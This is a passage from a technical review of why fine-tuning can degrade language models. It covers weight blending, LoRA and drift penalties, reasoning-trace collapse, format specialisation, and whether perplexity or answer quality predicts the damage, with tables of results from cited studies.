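The gains from blending are small for a test of 80 questions, but blending also raised all three scores when Hao and colleagues used a different penalty, so it did better in all six comparisons. The test measures the skill that the models were trained on. If training had stopped at the best point for that skill, moving back towards the untuned model would have lowered the score. The result therefore shows that training went too far, which Hao and colleagues call overadaptation. But they compared the blends with tuned models that had started as base models with little ability to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that training made the models worse in the domain.

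Their theory models pretraining and fine-tuning as two linear regressions with more adjustable weights than examples. Fine-tuning without restraint finds the weights closest to the pretrained ones that fit every new example exactly, including its noise. The untuned model has high bias, meaning it is systematically wrong on the new task, while the tuned model has high variance, meaning its weights depend on which examples were in the training set. A blend of the two models has some of each error.

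The argument is easiest to follow with one weight. Let *d* be the distance from the untuned value to the best value for the task, and suppose that training lands on the best value plus random noise with variance *v*. The expected squared error of a blend is then

$$(1-\tau)^2 d^2 + \tau^2 v$$

which is smallest at τ = *d*²/(*d*² + *v*). The table takes *v* = 1 and compares a weak model that starts far from the best value (*d* = 3) with a strong one that starts close to it (*d* = 0.5).

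| Model | Error, untuned | Error, fully tuned | Error, best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 9 | 1 | 0.9, at τ = 0.9 |
| Strong | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2, at τ = 0.2 |

The same noisy training cuts the weak model's error by a factor of nine but makes the strong model four times worse. This would explain why the same data can help one model and harm another.

However, blending can also help when the answers themselves are at fault. Suppose the best value for the strong model is still 0.5 away, but the reference answers consistently pull the weight to a distance of 3, with no noise. A blend with τ = 1/6 then gives exactly the best value. More data would distinguish the two cases, because it averages out noise but does not reduce a consistent pull. In Huang and colleagues' programming runs, 80,000 examples did not prevent a severe drop, which suggests a consistent pull.

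### Models with longer pretraining

Fine-tuning may damage some models more easily than others. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took published copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The untuned copies kept improving with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on school science questions. The AlpacaEval result is in-domain and the science result concerns forgetting, but both compare one tuned model with another rather than a tuned model with its untuned copy.

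To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on up to 128 billion tokens of web text and added random noise to their weights. Noise of the same size did more harm to models with longer pretraining. The noise made the models worse at predicting web text, so they had forgotten some of their pretraining without seeing any reference answers. This shows that a change to the weights can do damage through its size alone, and that the amount of damage depends on how long the model was pretrained.

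Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. At high enough rates, longer pretraining also led to worse predictions on held-out text from the fine-tuning domain. Springer and colleagues attribute the fragility to models learning features one after another during pretraining.

This may be another reason strong models lose more, besides having more to lose. But the effect did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so it is unclear whether it applies to the larger models in most of the studies of in-domain drops.

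### The remedies in practice

The easiest remedy is a lower learning rate. Lin and colleagues give no rule for choosing it, so in practice one has to train at several rates and compare the results on held-out questions.

Early stopping means saving copies of the model during training and keeping the one that scores best on held-out questions. The choice should depend on accuracy rather than loss, because the loss can improve while accuracy falls. The candidates should include the untuned model, which is the right choice if every tuned copy scores lower. The winner should then be tested on a separate set of questions, because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

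Prashant and colleagues compared several other remedies on the invented-author facts, searching for good settings for each. The last column shows the average change on four general tests.

| Qwen3-4B | Score on new facts | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 53.5 | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 |
| Drift penalty | 83.5 | −5.4 |
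| Blending | 82.5 | −15.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |

LoRA learned almost as much as full fine-tuning here and forgot almost as much. In Lin and colleagues' tests it learned very little. At the smaller learning rate it reached 18% on MedCalc, compared with 53% for full fine-tuning, and its general average was lower, at 49.04 against 69.24. At the larger rate it kept more general ability than full fine-tuning on average, 48.27 against 38.05, but still reached only 27% on MedCalc. Both rates were probably too low for LoRA, which worked best at about ten times the usual rate in the Thinking Machines experiments. LoRA doesn't reliably prevent in-domain drops either. In all six Shadow-FT comparisons, the directly tuned models lost ability after LoRA training on small datasets.

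A drift penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the squared distance between the current weights and the untuned ones. It reduced forgetting by nearly half in Prashant and colleagues' test, but barely changed either score in Lin and colleagues' tests at the larger learning rate. Diao and colleagues' KL penalty, which limits drift in the model's predictions instead of its weights, clearly helped only one of their three students. Hao and colleagues found that a drift penalty raised the in-domain scores of all three of their models. But for two of them, the penalty on large weights, which pulls weights towards zero instead of towards the untuned model, worked better. So some of the benefit comes from restraining training in general, not from staying close to the starting point.

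Blending needs no further training, so one can try many values of τ on a finished model. The method comes from image recognition, where *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports that it improved accuracy on seven of the datasets used for fine-tuning. Results with language models are mixed. At Lin and colleagues' larger learning rate, blending raised the general average from 38.05 to 64.43 but lowered the MedCalc score from 55.83 to 40.12. Prashant and colleagues found that blending made forgetting worse. They chose each method's settings by its score on the new facts, which may have favoured a blend with a model that had been trained very hard.

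SCALE, which Li and colleagues propose in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (September 2026), replaces the single blending weight with a strength that varies from token to token. They first train a LoRA change in the ordinary way and then freeze it. Next, for each weight matrix that LoRA changed, they train a small gate that reads the matrix's input *h* and computes a strength λ. The output is then

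$$W h + \lambda\, \Delta W h$$

where *W* is the original matrix and Δ*W* the frozen change. Suppose that, for some token, the original matrix gives 2.0 and the change adds 0.5.

- λ = 1 gives 2.5, the same as ordinary fine-tuning.
- λ = 0.4 weakens the change and gives 2.2.
- λ = −0.5 reverses it and gives 1.75.
- λ = 1.5 strengthens it and gives 2.75.

The gates are trained to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, without using the reference tokens as targets. Li and colleagues show in a simplified case with two possible answers that this strengthens helpful changes if the model already favours the right answer, and harmful ones if it favours the wrong answer. SCALE should therefore work best on strong models, but the tests used base models, two of them specialised in maths. Its average maths scores were 37.84, 43.60 and 36.57, which were 5.03, 6.08 and 1.91 points higher than DFT's.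 These gains are in-domain, but some of the improvement may come from greater confidence, as with DFT, rather than better reasoning.

### Scores that dip and recover

Stopping training earlier can increase the damage, which would not happen if damage always grew with the amount of training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained base models for eight epochs on about 20,000 maths problems, with long reasoning traces written by Qwen3-32B and checked for correct answers. In some runs, maths scores dipped briefly, then recovered and climbed well above the starting level. Scores on coding, science and instruction following often dipped further and took longer to recover, but many ended above the untuned model's. The maths dip is a loss in the training domain, while the other dips are temporary forgetting of other skills.

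The models' answers also grew much longer early in training, when the models kept returning to unproductive approaches, and then shortened as accuracy recovered. The early dip in accuracy therefore seems to be a stage at which the model has picked up the length of the new traces but cannot yet reason well in that form. Stopping training there would keep the worst version of the model. Training on TESSY's answers produced a similar dip and recovery in Qwen3-8B, a strong reasoning model.

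Ren and colleagues also tested whether repeating a small set does harm. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for the same number of steps in three ways:

| Training data | Epochs | Batch size | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 examples | 8 | 256 | 95.1 | 66.0 |
| About 2,500 examples | 8 | 32 | 94.9 | 61.7 |
| About 20,000 examples | 1 | 32 | 92.9 | 48.0 |

Eight passes through the small set worked much better than one pass through the large one. The untuned model had scored 77.8 and 14.7. In-domain maths scores fell late in training only in the most aggressive run, which used twice the usual learning rate, never reduced it, and lasted 16 epochs. These students were all base models with most of their improvement still to come, so the results don't show that long training is safe for a model that is already strong.

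A small training set does not always cause a large in-domain drop in an instruct model either. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, the small maths set, lowered its score on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by only 0.89%. Its engineering score fell by 11.97%, so nearly all the damage was forgetting outside maths.

This explanation is hardest to reconcile with runs that keep the training the same and change only the answers. Under Ren and colleagues' usual settings, the checked reasoning traces raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 76.8 to 90.1 on MATH-500, but solutions of uneven quality from NuminaMath lowered it to 72.5. In the programming experiment by Huang and colleagues, answers from the teacher alone lowered Qwen3-8B's scores, but TESSY's answers raised them. Shadow-FT also changed the weights while preserving the instruct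 model's ability, even when Wu and colleagues enlarged the change by half. The direction of the weight change therefore matters as well as its size.

Huang and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high as Lin and colleagues' smaller one. Training on the teacher's answers at a lower rate would probably have done less damage, but by keeping the student close to the untuned model. A lower rate can limit the harm from answers that pull the model in the wrong direction, but it can't make those answers improve the model.

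## The view that the reference answers leave out the reasoning

Many domain datasets contain only a question, a short explanation and an answer. People rarely write out all their working, and the companies behind some strong models don't publish their models' reasoning. A reasoning model trained on such data can learn to answer without working through the problem first, and may then fail on problems that require it. Missing reasoning can't explain the drop in Huang and colleagues' programming runs, where the reference answers included full reasoning traces.

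### How a model learns to skip its working

A reasoning model writes its trace between an opening marker and a closing marker, then gives its final answer. When the training data has no trace, the training software either inserts both markers with nothing between them or leaves them both out.

The reference text differs from what the untuned model would usually write at the very start of the reply, where it leaves the reasoning trace empty. Suppose the untuned model gives a probability of 0.001 to closing the trace immediately. That single token adds 6.9 to the loss, about as much as 65 answer tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The answers vary between examples but the empty trace doesn't, so every batch pushes the model towards closing the trace immediately. Raising the probability of this one token can remove thousands of tokens of working from the model's replies.

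Qwen3 models are especially vulnerable because they already treat an empty trace as a signal to skip reasoning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when a user turns reasoning off, the software inserts an empty trace at the start of the reply, and that Alibaba trained the models to answer directly after it. Fine-tuning on data with empty traces therefore trains them to turn off their own reasoning.

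### Measuring the loss of reasoning

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang define the collapse as a model gradually losing its ability to produce valid reasoning traces during fine-tuning. A trace is valid if it is complete, contains some text and can be separated from the final answer. The reasoning doesn't have to be correct or useful.

They report three main measures: overall accuracy, the share of replies with a valid trace, and accuracy on those replies alone. If *V* is the share of valid traces, then

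$$\text{accuracy} = V \times A_{\text{valid}} + (1 - V) \times A_{\text{invalid}}$$

where $A_{\text{valid}}$ and $A_{\text{invalid}}$ are the accuracies with and without a valid trace. The first two rows of this invented example show how a model's score can collapse even though it reasons as well as before:

| Invented example | Valid traces | Accuracy with a valid trace | Accuracy without one | Overall accuracy |
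|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| After training | 30% | 82% | 40% | 53% |
| After training, if direct answers also improve | 30% | 82% | 85% | 84% |

In the second row, overall accuracy falls by 25 points even though accuracy with a valid trace rises by two points. In the third row, the model loses just as many traces, but its overall accuracy rises because it has learned to answer well without them.

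Accuracy on answers with a valid trace is not directly comparable before and after training, because it covers different questions each time. If a tuned model still reasons mainly on easy questions, this accuracy can rise even if its reasoning has not improved.

### Four models trained on chemistry

Twist and colleagues trained four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions, each answered with an explanation followed by the final answer. The models were Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Nvidia's Nemotron-7B and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-3-7B. They trained each model with LoRA for three epochs, or about 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 256 held-out chemistry questions, 256 GSM8K questions and 256 programming problems.

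They trained each model in two ways, leaving out the trace markers or including an empty trace, with two random seeds for each. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, with the percentage of valid traces in brackets.

| Model | Chemistry, untuned | Chemistry, no markers | Chemistry, empty trace | GSM8K, untuned | GSM8K, no markers | GSM8K, empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9 (73) | 52.3 (0) | 54.1 (0) | 95.3 (98) | 96.3 (96) | 79.5 (60) |
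| Nemotron-7B | 34.0 (73) | 53.5 (0) | 51.4 (0) | 94.5 (100) | 92.4 (99) | 93.0 (100) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 (57) | 54.5 (0) | 43.2 (71) | 85.9 (94) | 69.9 (59) | 70.1 (100) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8 (84) | 19.9 (59) | 22.9 (62) | 96.5 (100) | 41.4 (45) | 74.8 (80) |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped reasoning about chemistry altogether, yet their chemistry scores rose by 17 to 25 points. When Qwen3-8B was trained with empty traces, its share of valid traces fell to about 10% by step 400 and to zero by step 700, just over one epoch. Before training, 27% of its chemistry replies never finished their reasoning, and none of those counted as correct. Even on the replies it finished, it scored only 39.6%, which is lower than its score after training, when it answered directly.

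The GSM8K scores fit the invented example less closely than they first appear to. Training on empty traces lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.3 to 79.5, while its accuracy on replies with a valid trace was 98.4%. Of all replies, 22% had empty traces and 18% had unfinished ones. An unfinished trace leaves no final answer, so those replies were almost certainly all wrong. The overall score then implies about 93% accuracy on replies with empty traces. Nearly all the drop therefore came from reasoning that the model started but didn't finish, rather than from reasoning it skipped.

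Olmo-3-7B had the same problem more severely. After training without markers, it left 55% of its GSM8K traces unfinished. Almost none had reached the length limit, so the model was ending its replies partway through its reasoning.

After training with empty traces, R1-Distill-Llama-8B still wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K question but scored 16 points lower than before, so missing reasoning can't explain the loss.

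The GSM8K losses are forgetting, because the models were trained on chemistry. There was no clear in-domain drop on chemistry, where all four models had started out weak. Twist and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen3-8B on 2,674 school maths problems, with empty traces, and separately on the same number of coding examples. After the maths training, valid traces quickly disappeared on GSM8K, where the untuned model had been strong. After the code training, they disappeared most clearly on programming problems. Valid traces thus tend to disappear most in the domain the model was trained on.

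A lower learning rate delayed the collapse in the chemistry runs, but the models also learned less chemistry.

### When skipping the reasoning lowers the score

Fine-tuning on answers that leave out the reasoning should hurt a model most on tasks where reasoning had helped it. *Exploring self-distilled reasoning for supervised fine-tuning with Amazon Nova*, a company post about Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model, reports scores that can be used to check this. Turning reasoning on barely changed the untuned model's scores on the three tasks Amazon later trained it on, but raised its score on a separate maths test from 12.9% to 70%. Amazon trained the model on answers without reasoning traces and tested it with reasoning on.

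| Training task | Untuned, reasoning off | Untuned, reasoning on | After training | Maths test after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 55.6 | 55.4 | 63.8 | 0 |
| Extracting details from congressional hearings | 45.0 | 45.0 | 61.3 | 6.3 |
| Reading invoices | 82.1 | 81.4 | 88.1 | 9.6 |

The model improved at every task it trained on but lost nearly all its ability in maths. If it had trained on a task where reasoning mattered as much as it did in maths, the same loss might have appeared as a drop on that task. Comparing the untuned model's scores with reasoning on and off is therefore a low-compute way to estimate the risk before training.

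*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT on a dataset without reasoning traces lowered a reasoning model's in-domain accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its replies much shorter. This result alone doesn't show that one change caused the other.

Mixing in a small share of examples without reasoning can also lower a model's scores. In *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025), adding such examples to Qwen3-8B's training data made its answers to AIME24 problems about a fifth as long and lowered its score from 76.6% to 43.3%, a loss of about ten of the 30 problems. On the easier GSM8K questions, it lost only 2.7 points. Scores fell noticeably even when 1% of the training examples lacked reasoning.

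Whether fine-tuning lowers a model's score can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. After Qwen3-8B trained on the decisions alone in *Why2Speak*, its score fell when it reasoned first, partly because it intervened in 62% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, up from 23%. But when it answered immediately, its score rose from 0.096 to 0.620, higher than the untuned model's 0.536 with reasoning. The tuning would therefore help a developer who needed only the decisions, but hurt one who also wanted to read the model's reasons. The larger Qwen3-30B improved in both modes, from 0.494 to 0.562 with reasoning and from 0.104 to 0.713 without it, though on only 200 test items.

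A tester can check whether a model has only stopped opening its reasoning trace by writing the opening marker for it. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, did this with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved about 95% of a set of competition maths problems when it reasoned. Sheikh trained the model with LoRA on its own correct solutions, then continued the same LoRA training for 20 steps on puzzles with bare answers. After the puzzle training, with the trace opened for it, a version that had seen 4,480 solutions once each still solved 94.8% of the maths problems, while a version that had seen 579 solutions about eight times each solved only 22.5%.

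Training on bare answers therefore did little harm to one model and great harm to another that had scored equally well beforehand. The difference came from how often the earlier training had repeated its texts. But even the version that had seen each solution once fell to 13.3% when Sheikh merged the first round of training into the original weights and started a new LoRA run on the puzzles. A low score in this test also doesn't prove that a model can no longer reason, because the model can close its reasoning trace as soon as a tester opens it.

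### Keeping the reasoning during training

Twist and colleagues tested three remedies. Two are forms of masking, which leaves chosen tokens out of the training loss. The model still reads those tokens but isn't trained to produce them.

- In masked training, the loss leaves out the empty trace but still covers the question and the answer.
- In response-only training, the loss covers only the answer.
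- With teacher traces, GPT-5-mini receives each question with its answer and writes a concise summary of the steps between them. The model then trains on the summary and the answer together. GPT-5-mini produced usable summaries for 90% of the examples.

Masking prevents the largest correction in ordinary training, which makes the model more likely to close its reasoning trace immediately. The model then learns to answer after an empty trace but not to produce one. This may also be why the student models in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* lost less ability when they trained on final answers with reasoning switched off.

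The next table again gives accuracy, with the percentage of valid traces in brackets.

| Model | Chemistry, masked | Chemistry, response only | Chemistry, teacher traces | GSM8K, masked | GSM8K, response only | GSM8K, teacher traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 (81) | 45.1 (83) | 50.8 (99) | 96.5 (100) | 96.5 (100) | 96.7 (100) |
| Nemotron-7B | 44.3 (75) | 50.0 (82) | 44.7 (98) | 94.7 (100) | 92.6 (100) | 92.8 (100) |
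| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.8 (62) | 38.9 (54) | 55.3 (98) | 71.7 (100) | 77.5 (99) | 68.4 (100) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.7 (62) | 31.8 (71) | 10.9 (24) | 64.8 (69) | 49.8 (53) | 21.1 (22) |

All three remedies preserved Qwen3-8B's reasoning and its GSM8K score. With masking, the model improved less at chemistry, reaching 43% to 45%, compared with 54% when it trained on empty traces and stopped reasoning. Most of that gap came from chemistry replies that it still failed to finish. On replies with a valid trace, it scored 52% to 54%, about the same as when it answered directly. Reasoning therefore gave it no clear advantage in chemistry, but it could still reason on tasks that need it. The larger Qwen3-14B also kept most of its valid traces under all three remedies while improving at chemistry.

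Teacher traces, the remedy that puts reasoning back into the data, gave the best chemistry results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the worst for Olmo-3-7B, whose score fell from 23.8% to 10.9%. This is the only clear in-domain drop among the final chemistry scores. Most of Olmo-3-7B's replies again stopped before the end of the trace, although every summary in the training data had a closing marker. Twist and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier reinforcement learning may interact badly with SFT, but they didn't test this.

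None of the remedies restored R1-Distill-Llama-8B's GSM8K score, which was 85.9% before training. The model still lost 8 to 17 points, even though it wrote valid traces almost every time. A model can therefore keep the form of its reasoning while the quality declines.

Adding traces to only some of the data may not be enough. Amazon's post reports that, in a run on questions about images, Nova 2 Lite kept its maths ability when three quarters of the examples had traces, but its score fell from 66.6% to 21.7% and then to about 3% as that share shrank. The model wrote no reasoning when a quarter or fewer of the examples had traces. Qwen3-8B did well in the chemistry experiment with traces missing from a tenth of the examples, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that 1% is enough to do harm. The studies used different training data and possibly different learning rates, so they don't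 establish a safe share.

Masking can also preserve the reasoning without improving the decisions. *Why2Speak* trained Qwen3-8B on its own traces, with the loss covering only the final decision. The model still reasoned in about 99% of its replies but decided no better than before. The training set included only traces that led to the right decision, so it contained no examples of the mistakes the model needed to correct.

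### Changes of format

A model that learns to skip its reasoning trace has learned the form of the reference answers, and it can do so before it learns much about their content. Wang, Si and colleagues described this effect, which they called format specialisation, in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), before reasoning models were common. They trained mT5, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and reply "True" or "False". After 300 steps, it also answered "True" or "False" to 90% of unrelated trivia questions. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests for a German translation.

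To show that the model learned the format first, one experiment used shuffled labels, which left only the format to learn. At the start of training, the corrections from the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction as those from the real data. After 400 steps, the two sets of corrections had little in common.

Their remedy, ProMoT, trains in two stages. First, it keeps the model fixed and trains a short sequence of vectors placed before each question. These vectors absorb most of the format. Then it fixes the vectors and trains the model. For tasks with a different format, the user removes the vectors. The method reduced forgetting while reaching similar scores on the trained task. Masking also keeps an unwanted format from changing the model.

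A change of format can also make a drop look larger than it is. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, used 40 Korean conference sessions on medicine and finance to build four sets of about 2,600 to 2,800 question-and-answer pairs each, with short answers. They fine-tuned models from two families on each set, using LoRA for three epochs with two random seeds, then tested them on multiple-choice questions.

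Fine-tuning appeared to lower scores by 3.1 points when every model was given plain text to continue, but by 1.6 points when each model was tested in the format that suited it best. Fine-tuning had accustomed the models to a chat format, so the plain-text test put them at a disadvantage. About half the apparent loss therefore came from the mismatch between the training and test formats.

The remaining loss was small but consistent. The tuned model beat its untuned version in only 9 of 96 comparisons. Scores fell by 1.93 points on the medical and financial tests and by 0.98 on MMLU, from 71.8% to 70.8%. They fell more in the domains the models had trained on, where training should have helped most.

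Shin and Kim argue that their training method did not cause the damage. They reason that forgetting would have lowered MMLU scores most, and that overfitting would have made the damage vary with the size of the training set, which it did not. But the largest of their four sets was only about 6% bigger than the smallest, so they could hardly have detected an effect of size.

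## Whether answer quality or unlikely wording predicts the damage

Two properties of a set of reference answers are easy to measure before fine-tuning and might predict whether the answers will harm a strong model. One is quality, which can be judged by whether the answers are correct, how highly a grading model scores them, or how capable their writer is. The other is perplexity under the untuned model, which measures how unlikely that model finds their wording. Several recent studies found that perplexity predicts the harm better, but it fails in some of the comparisons where it would be most useful.

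### Four sets of answers to the same problems

Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, kept the problems the same and changed only the answers. They let Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths-specialised base model, attempt 100,000 competition problems eight times each, and kept the roughly 34,000 that it solved at least once. They then prepared four sets of answers:

- Own: one correct solution per problem from the student, after OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had removed stray text.
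- Repaired: the same solutions after GPT-5.2 had fixed errors and gaps, with instructions to change as little as possible.
- Published: the solutions that came with the problems.
- From scratch: new solutions by GPT-5.2.

The reward scores come from a model that grades maths solutions, and the perplexities come from the student. The student trained for one epoch on each set, once with plain SFT and once with DFT, which gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Accuracy is the average over five maths tests.

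| Answers | Reward score | Perplexity | Accuracy, DFT | Accuracy, plain SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.06 | 22.74 |
| Repaired | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.06 | 19.60 |
| Published | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.28 | 16.72 |
| From scratch | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.02 | 23.26 |

With DFT, accuracy fell as perplexity rose, and the answers with the highest reward score trained the worst model. With plain SFT, accuracy did not follow perplexity. GPT-5.2's solutions from scratch, which were the least likely under the student model, gave the best accuracy by half a point. That lead is about one question on AMC23, a 40-question competition test, so it is effectively a tie, but if perplexity predicted accuracy, those solutions would have come last. Qian, Yang and colleagues write in their summary that the stronger model's answers "consistently" did worse, and don't mention this result.

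DFT itself may produce some of the pattern. High-perplexity text tends to contain more of the tokens that DFT almost ignores, so a student trained with DFT would learn less from such text even if nothing in it were harmful. Most of the in-domain drops in the research come from plain SFT, which doesn't filter tokens this way.

Results for the other students were just as mixed. With DFT, each student's own answers gave the best accuracy. With plain SFT, they gave the best accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B but the worst for DeepSeek-Math-7B, at 7.5 compared with 10.5 for the solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch.

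The averages are also noisier than they look. Qian, Yang and colleagues describe each score as an average over 16 attempts per question, but every AIME24 score for the two Qwen students is a multiple of 1/30, and AIME24 has 30 questions. This suggests that each score comes from a single attempt per question, which would put the standard error of each five-test average at about two points. Under DFT, the 7-point gap between the student's own answers and GPT-5.2's is probably real, but the 3-point gap between the student's own answers and the repaired ones could be chance in any one run.

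Repeating the DFT runs at other settings helps with that doubt:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Own | Repaired | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 128 | 36.16 | 34.72 | 32.96 |
| 0.00002 | 256 | 35.42 | 35.26 | 33.60 |
| 0.00005 | 128 | 39.36 | 33.96 | 30.32 |
| 0.00005 | 256 | 37.06 | 34.06 | 30.02 |

Training on the student's own answers gave the best results every time, but its lead over training on the repaired answers ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points. The gaps were smallest with the lower learning rate and the larger batch, which move the weights least. How much the choice of answers matters therefore depends on how far training moves the weights.

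Qian, Yang and colleagues give no scores for the untuned models. Wu, Zhou and colleagues measured the same 1.5B model at 15.92 on the same five tests, which is below every accuracy in the first table. So the Qian study ranks answers by how much they helped a weak base model, and applies to harm in a strong one only by analogy.

Qian, Yang and colleagues measure answer quality and predictability, but both measures are less reliable than their single figures suggest. When they split each answer into quarters, the published solutions were more predictable to the student model than the repaired ones in the last three quarters, even though training on the published solutions produced a worse model. The quality scores depend on the grader. Two further grading models also gave the student's own answers their lowest score, but one of them scored the solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch almost as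 low (0.8525, against 0.8499 for the student's answers).

### Repairing answers in the student's style

GPT-5.2 changed more than the errors when it repaired the student model's answers. In one problem, the student had to find Anna's age from Kati's, knowing that Kati was between 13 and 18. It derived a wrong equation, tried 13, 14, 15 and 16, and reached the right answer, 25, by luck. The repaired version had the right equation and went straight to 15, the only age in the range that gives a whole number. Repaired answers were about a fifth shorter on average, with denser formulas and less trial and error. A student could do worse after training on them because the notation is unfamiliar or because they omit steps it relies on.

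To separate the repair from the rewriting, Qian, Yang and colleagues wrote a second prompt instructing the repairing model to correct the mathematics but keep the language indistinguishable from the student's draft. They used it with GPT-5.2 and with Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the student. They also had GPT-5.2 rate, from 1 to 5, how much of the student's reasoning each version preserved.

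| Answers | Reward score | Perplexity | Reasoning preserved | Accuracy, DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 1.47 | 1.52 | – | 37.06 |
| GPT-5.2, first prompt | 1.70 | 1.85 | 4.26 | 34.06 |
| GPT-5.2, style prompt | 1.81 | 1.78 | 4.07 | 38.21 |
| Qwen 72B, style prompt | 1.37 | 1.46 | 4.77 | 39.12 |

The two GPT-5.2 rows are the most informative because the same model repaired the same drafts and the perplexities are close, but accuracy differs by four points. The style prompt also gave a higher perplexity than the student's own answers without lowering accuracy. Average perplexity alone therefore doesn't explain these results. Closeness to the student's reasoning doesn't explain the four-point difference either, since the version that preserved less of that reasoning was more accurate.

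DFT complicates this result too. Under the style prompt, GPT-5.2 often added a heading such as "Key elements", which was extremely unlikely under the student model. The student's average loss on the word "Key" was 12.6, which corresponds to a probability of about three in a million. DFT gives such headings almost no weight, but plain SFT would not down-weight them. There is no plain SFT result for the style-prompted answers, so it is unclear whether they would keep their advantage.

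Shared formatting may also explain why other researchers have found that answers from stronger models make better training data. Qian, Yang and colleagues point to OpenMathInstruct-2, a maths dataset whose developers had strong and weak models write in the same concise format. The student trained on the stronger model's answers performed better.

### One teacher or several

Perplexity predicts harm best when a single teacher model writes all the answers. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) took maths solutions with correct final answers and divided each teacher's into thirds by how likely they were under the untuned student model. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 35.3% on seven maths tests before training.

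| Teacher | Least likely third | Middle third | Most likely third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 29.2 | 33.8 | 36.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 32.0 | 34.9 | 38.2 |

Training on the least likely third of the solutions lowered the student's score by 3 to 6 points, and only training on the most likely third raised it. The student was an instruct model tested in the same domain, and all the solutions were correct. Unlikely wording may not be the only cause of the drop, because the least likely solutions could also belong to the hardest problems.

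Ranking answers by their likelihood under the student fails when the answers come from different teachers. Just and colleagues generated long reasoning traces with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Students of two sizes assigned the highest likelihood to Qwen3-32B's traces, but training on those traces produced the worst models, and training on QwQ-32B's produced the best. For the larger student, choosing the likeliest of the three teachers' answers to each question did no better than choosing at random (63.2% for the likeliest, 65.1% for random).

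Their explanation is that an average over thousands of tokens mostly reflects how smoothly a text continues from itself. They propose scoring each step of the reasoning separately. If a solution has *p* steps, the score is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|}\log P_\theta\left(s_i^t \mid x,\; s_{i-k},\dots,s_{i-1},\; s_i^{<t}\right)$$

where *x* is the question, $s_i$ is step *i*, and the student sees only the *k* steps before it. Each step counts equally, however long it is. Suppose a solution has a 90-token step with an average log probability of −0.2 and a 10-token step with −2.0. The ordinary average is −0.38, which looks comfortable, but the average over steps is −1.1, because the short step was a surprise.

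This score ranked the teachers correctly with a short window, but the ranking gradually became wrong again as the window grew. Picking answers by this score raised the larger student to 72.6% and the smaller one to 44.0%, against 41.2% with whole-answer likelihood. All these students did better than before tuning, so the results show that the score can find better answers, but not that it can predict a drop.

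In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared teachers in a simpler way. They had each teacher restate the same questions, stopped it after 100 tokens, and measured the untuned student's loss on the restatements. They then trained the student on each teacher's answers to the same 1,000 maths questions. The higher the loss on a teacher's restatements, the worse the student trained on its answers did. This probably works where whole-answer perplexity fails because the restatements have the same content and about the same length, so they differ mostly in wording.

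Jin and colleagues use a similar loss to choose problems, but they keep the ones where it is high. After shifting the student's weights slightly, they measure the student's loss on the first 100 tokens of a teacher's reasoning and discard low-loss problems, which tend to be easy. A high loss can therefore come from a teacher's unusual wording, which is a reason to avoid that teacher, or from a hard problem that is worth keeping.

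### Perplexity without mismatch

In the LessWrong experiments, the perplexity of a teacher's chat replies correlated only weakly with the student's loss of maths ability. The lists of three-digit numbers were less predictable to the students than the same teacher's chat replies, but did much less harm.

A little arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose that at some position the teacher writes token *i* with frequency $q_i$ and the student predicts it with probability $p_i$. The student's average loss there splits into two parts:

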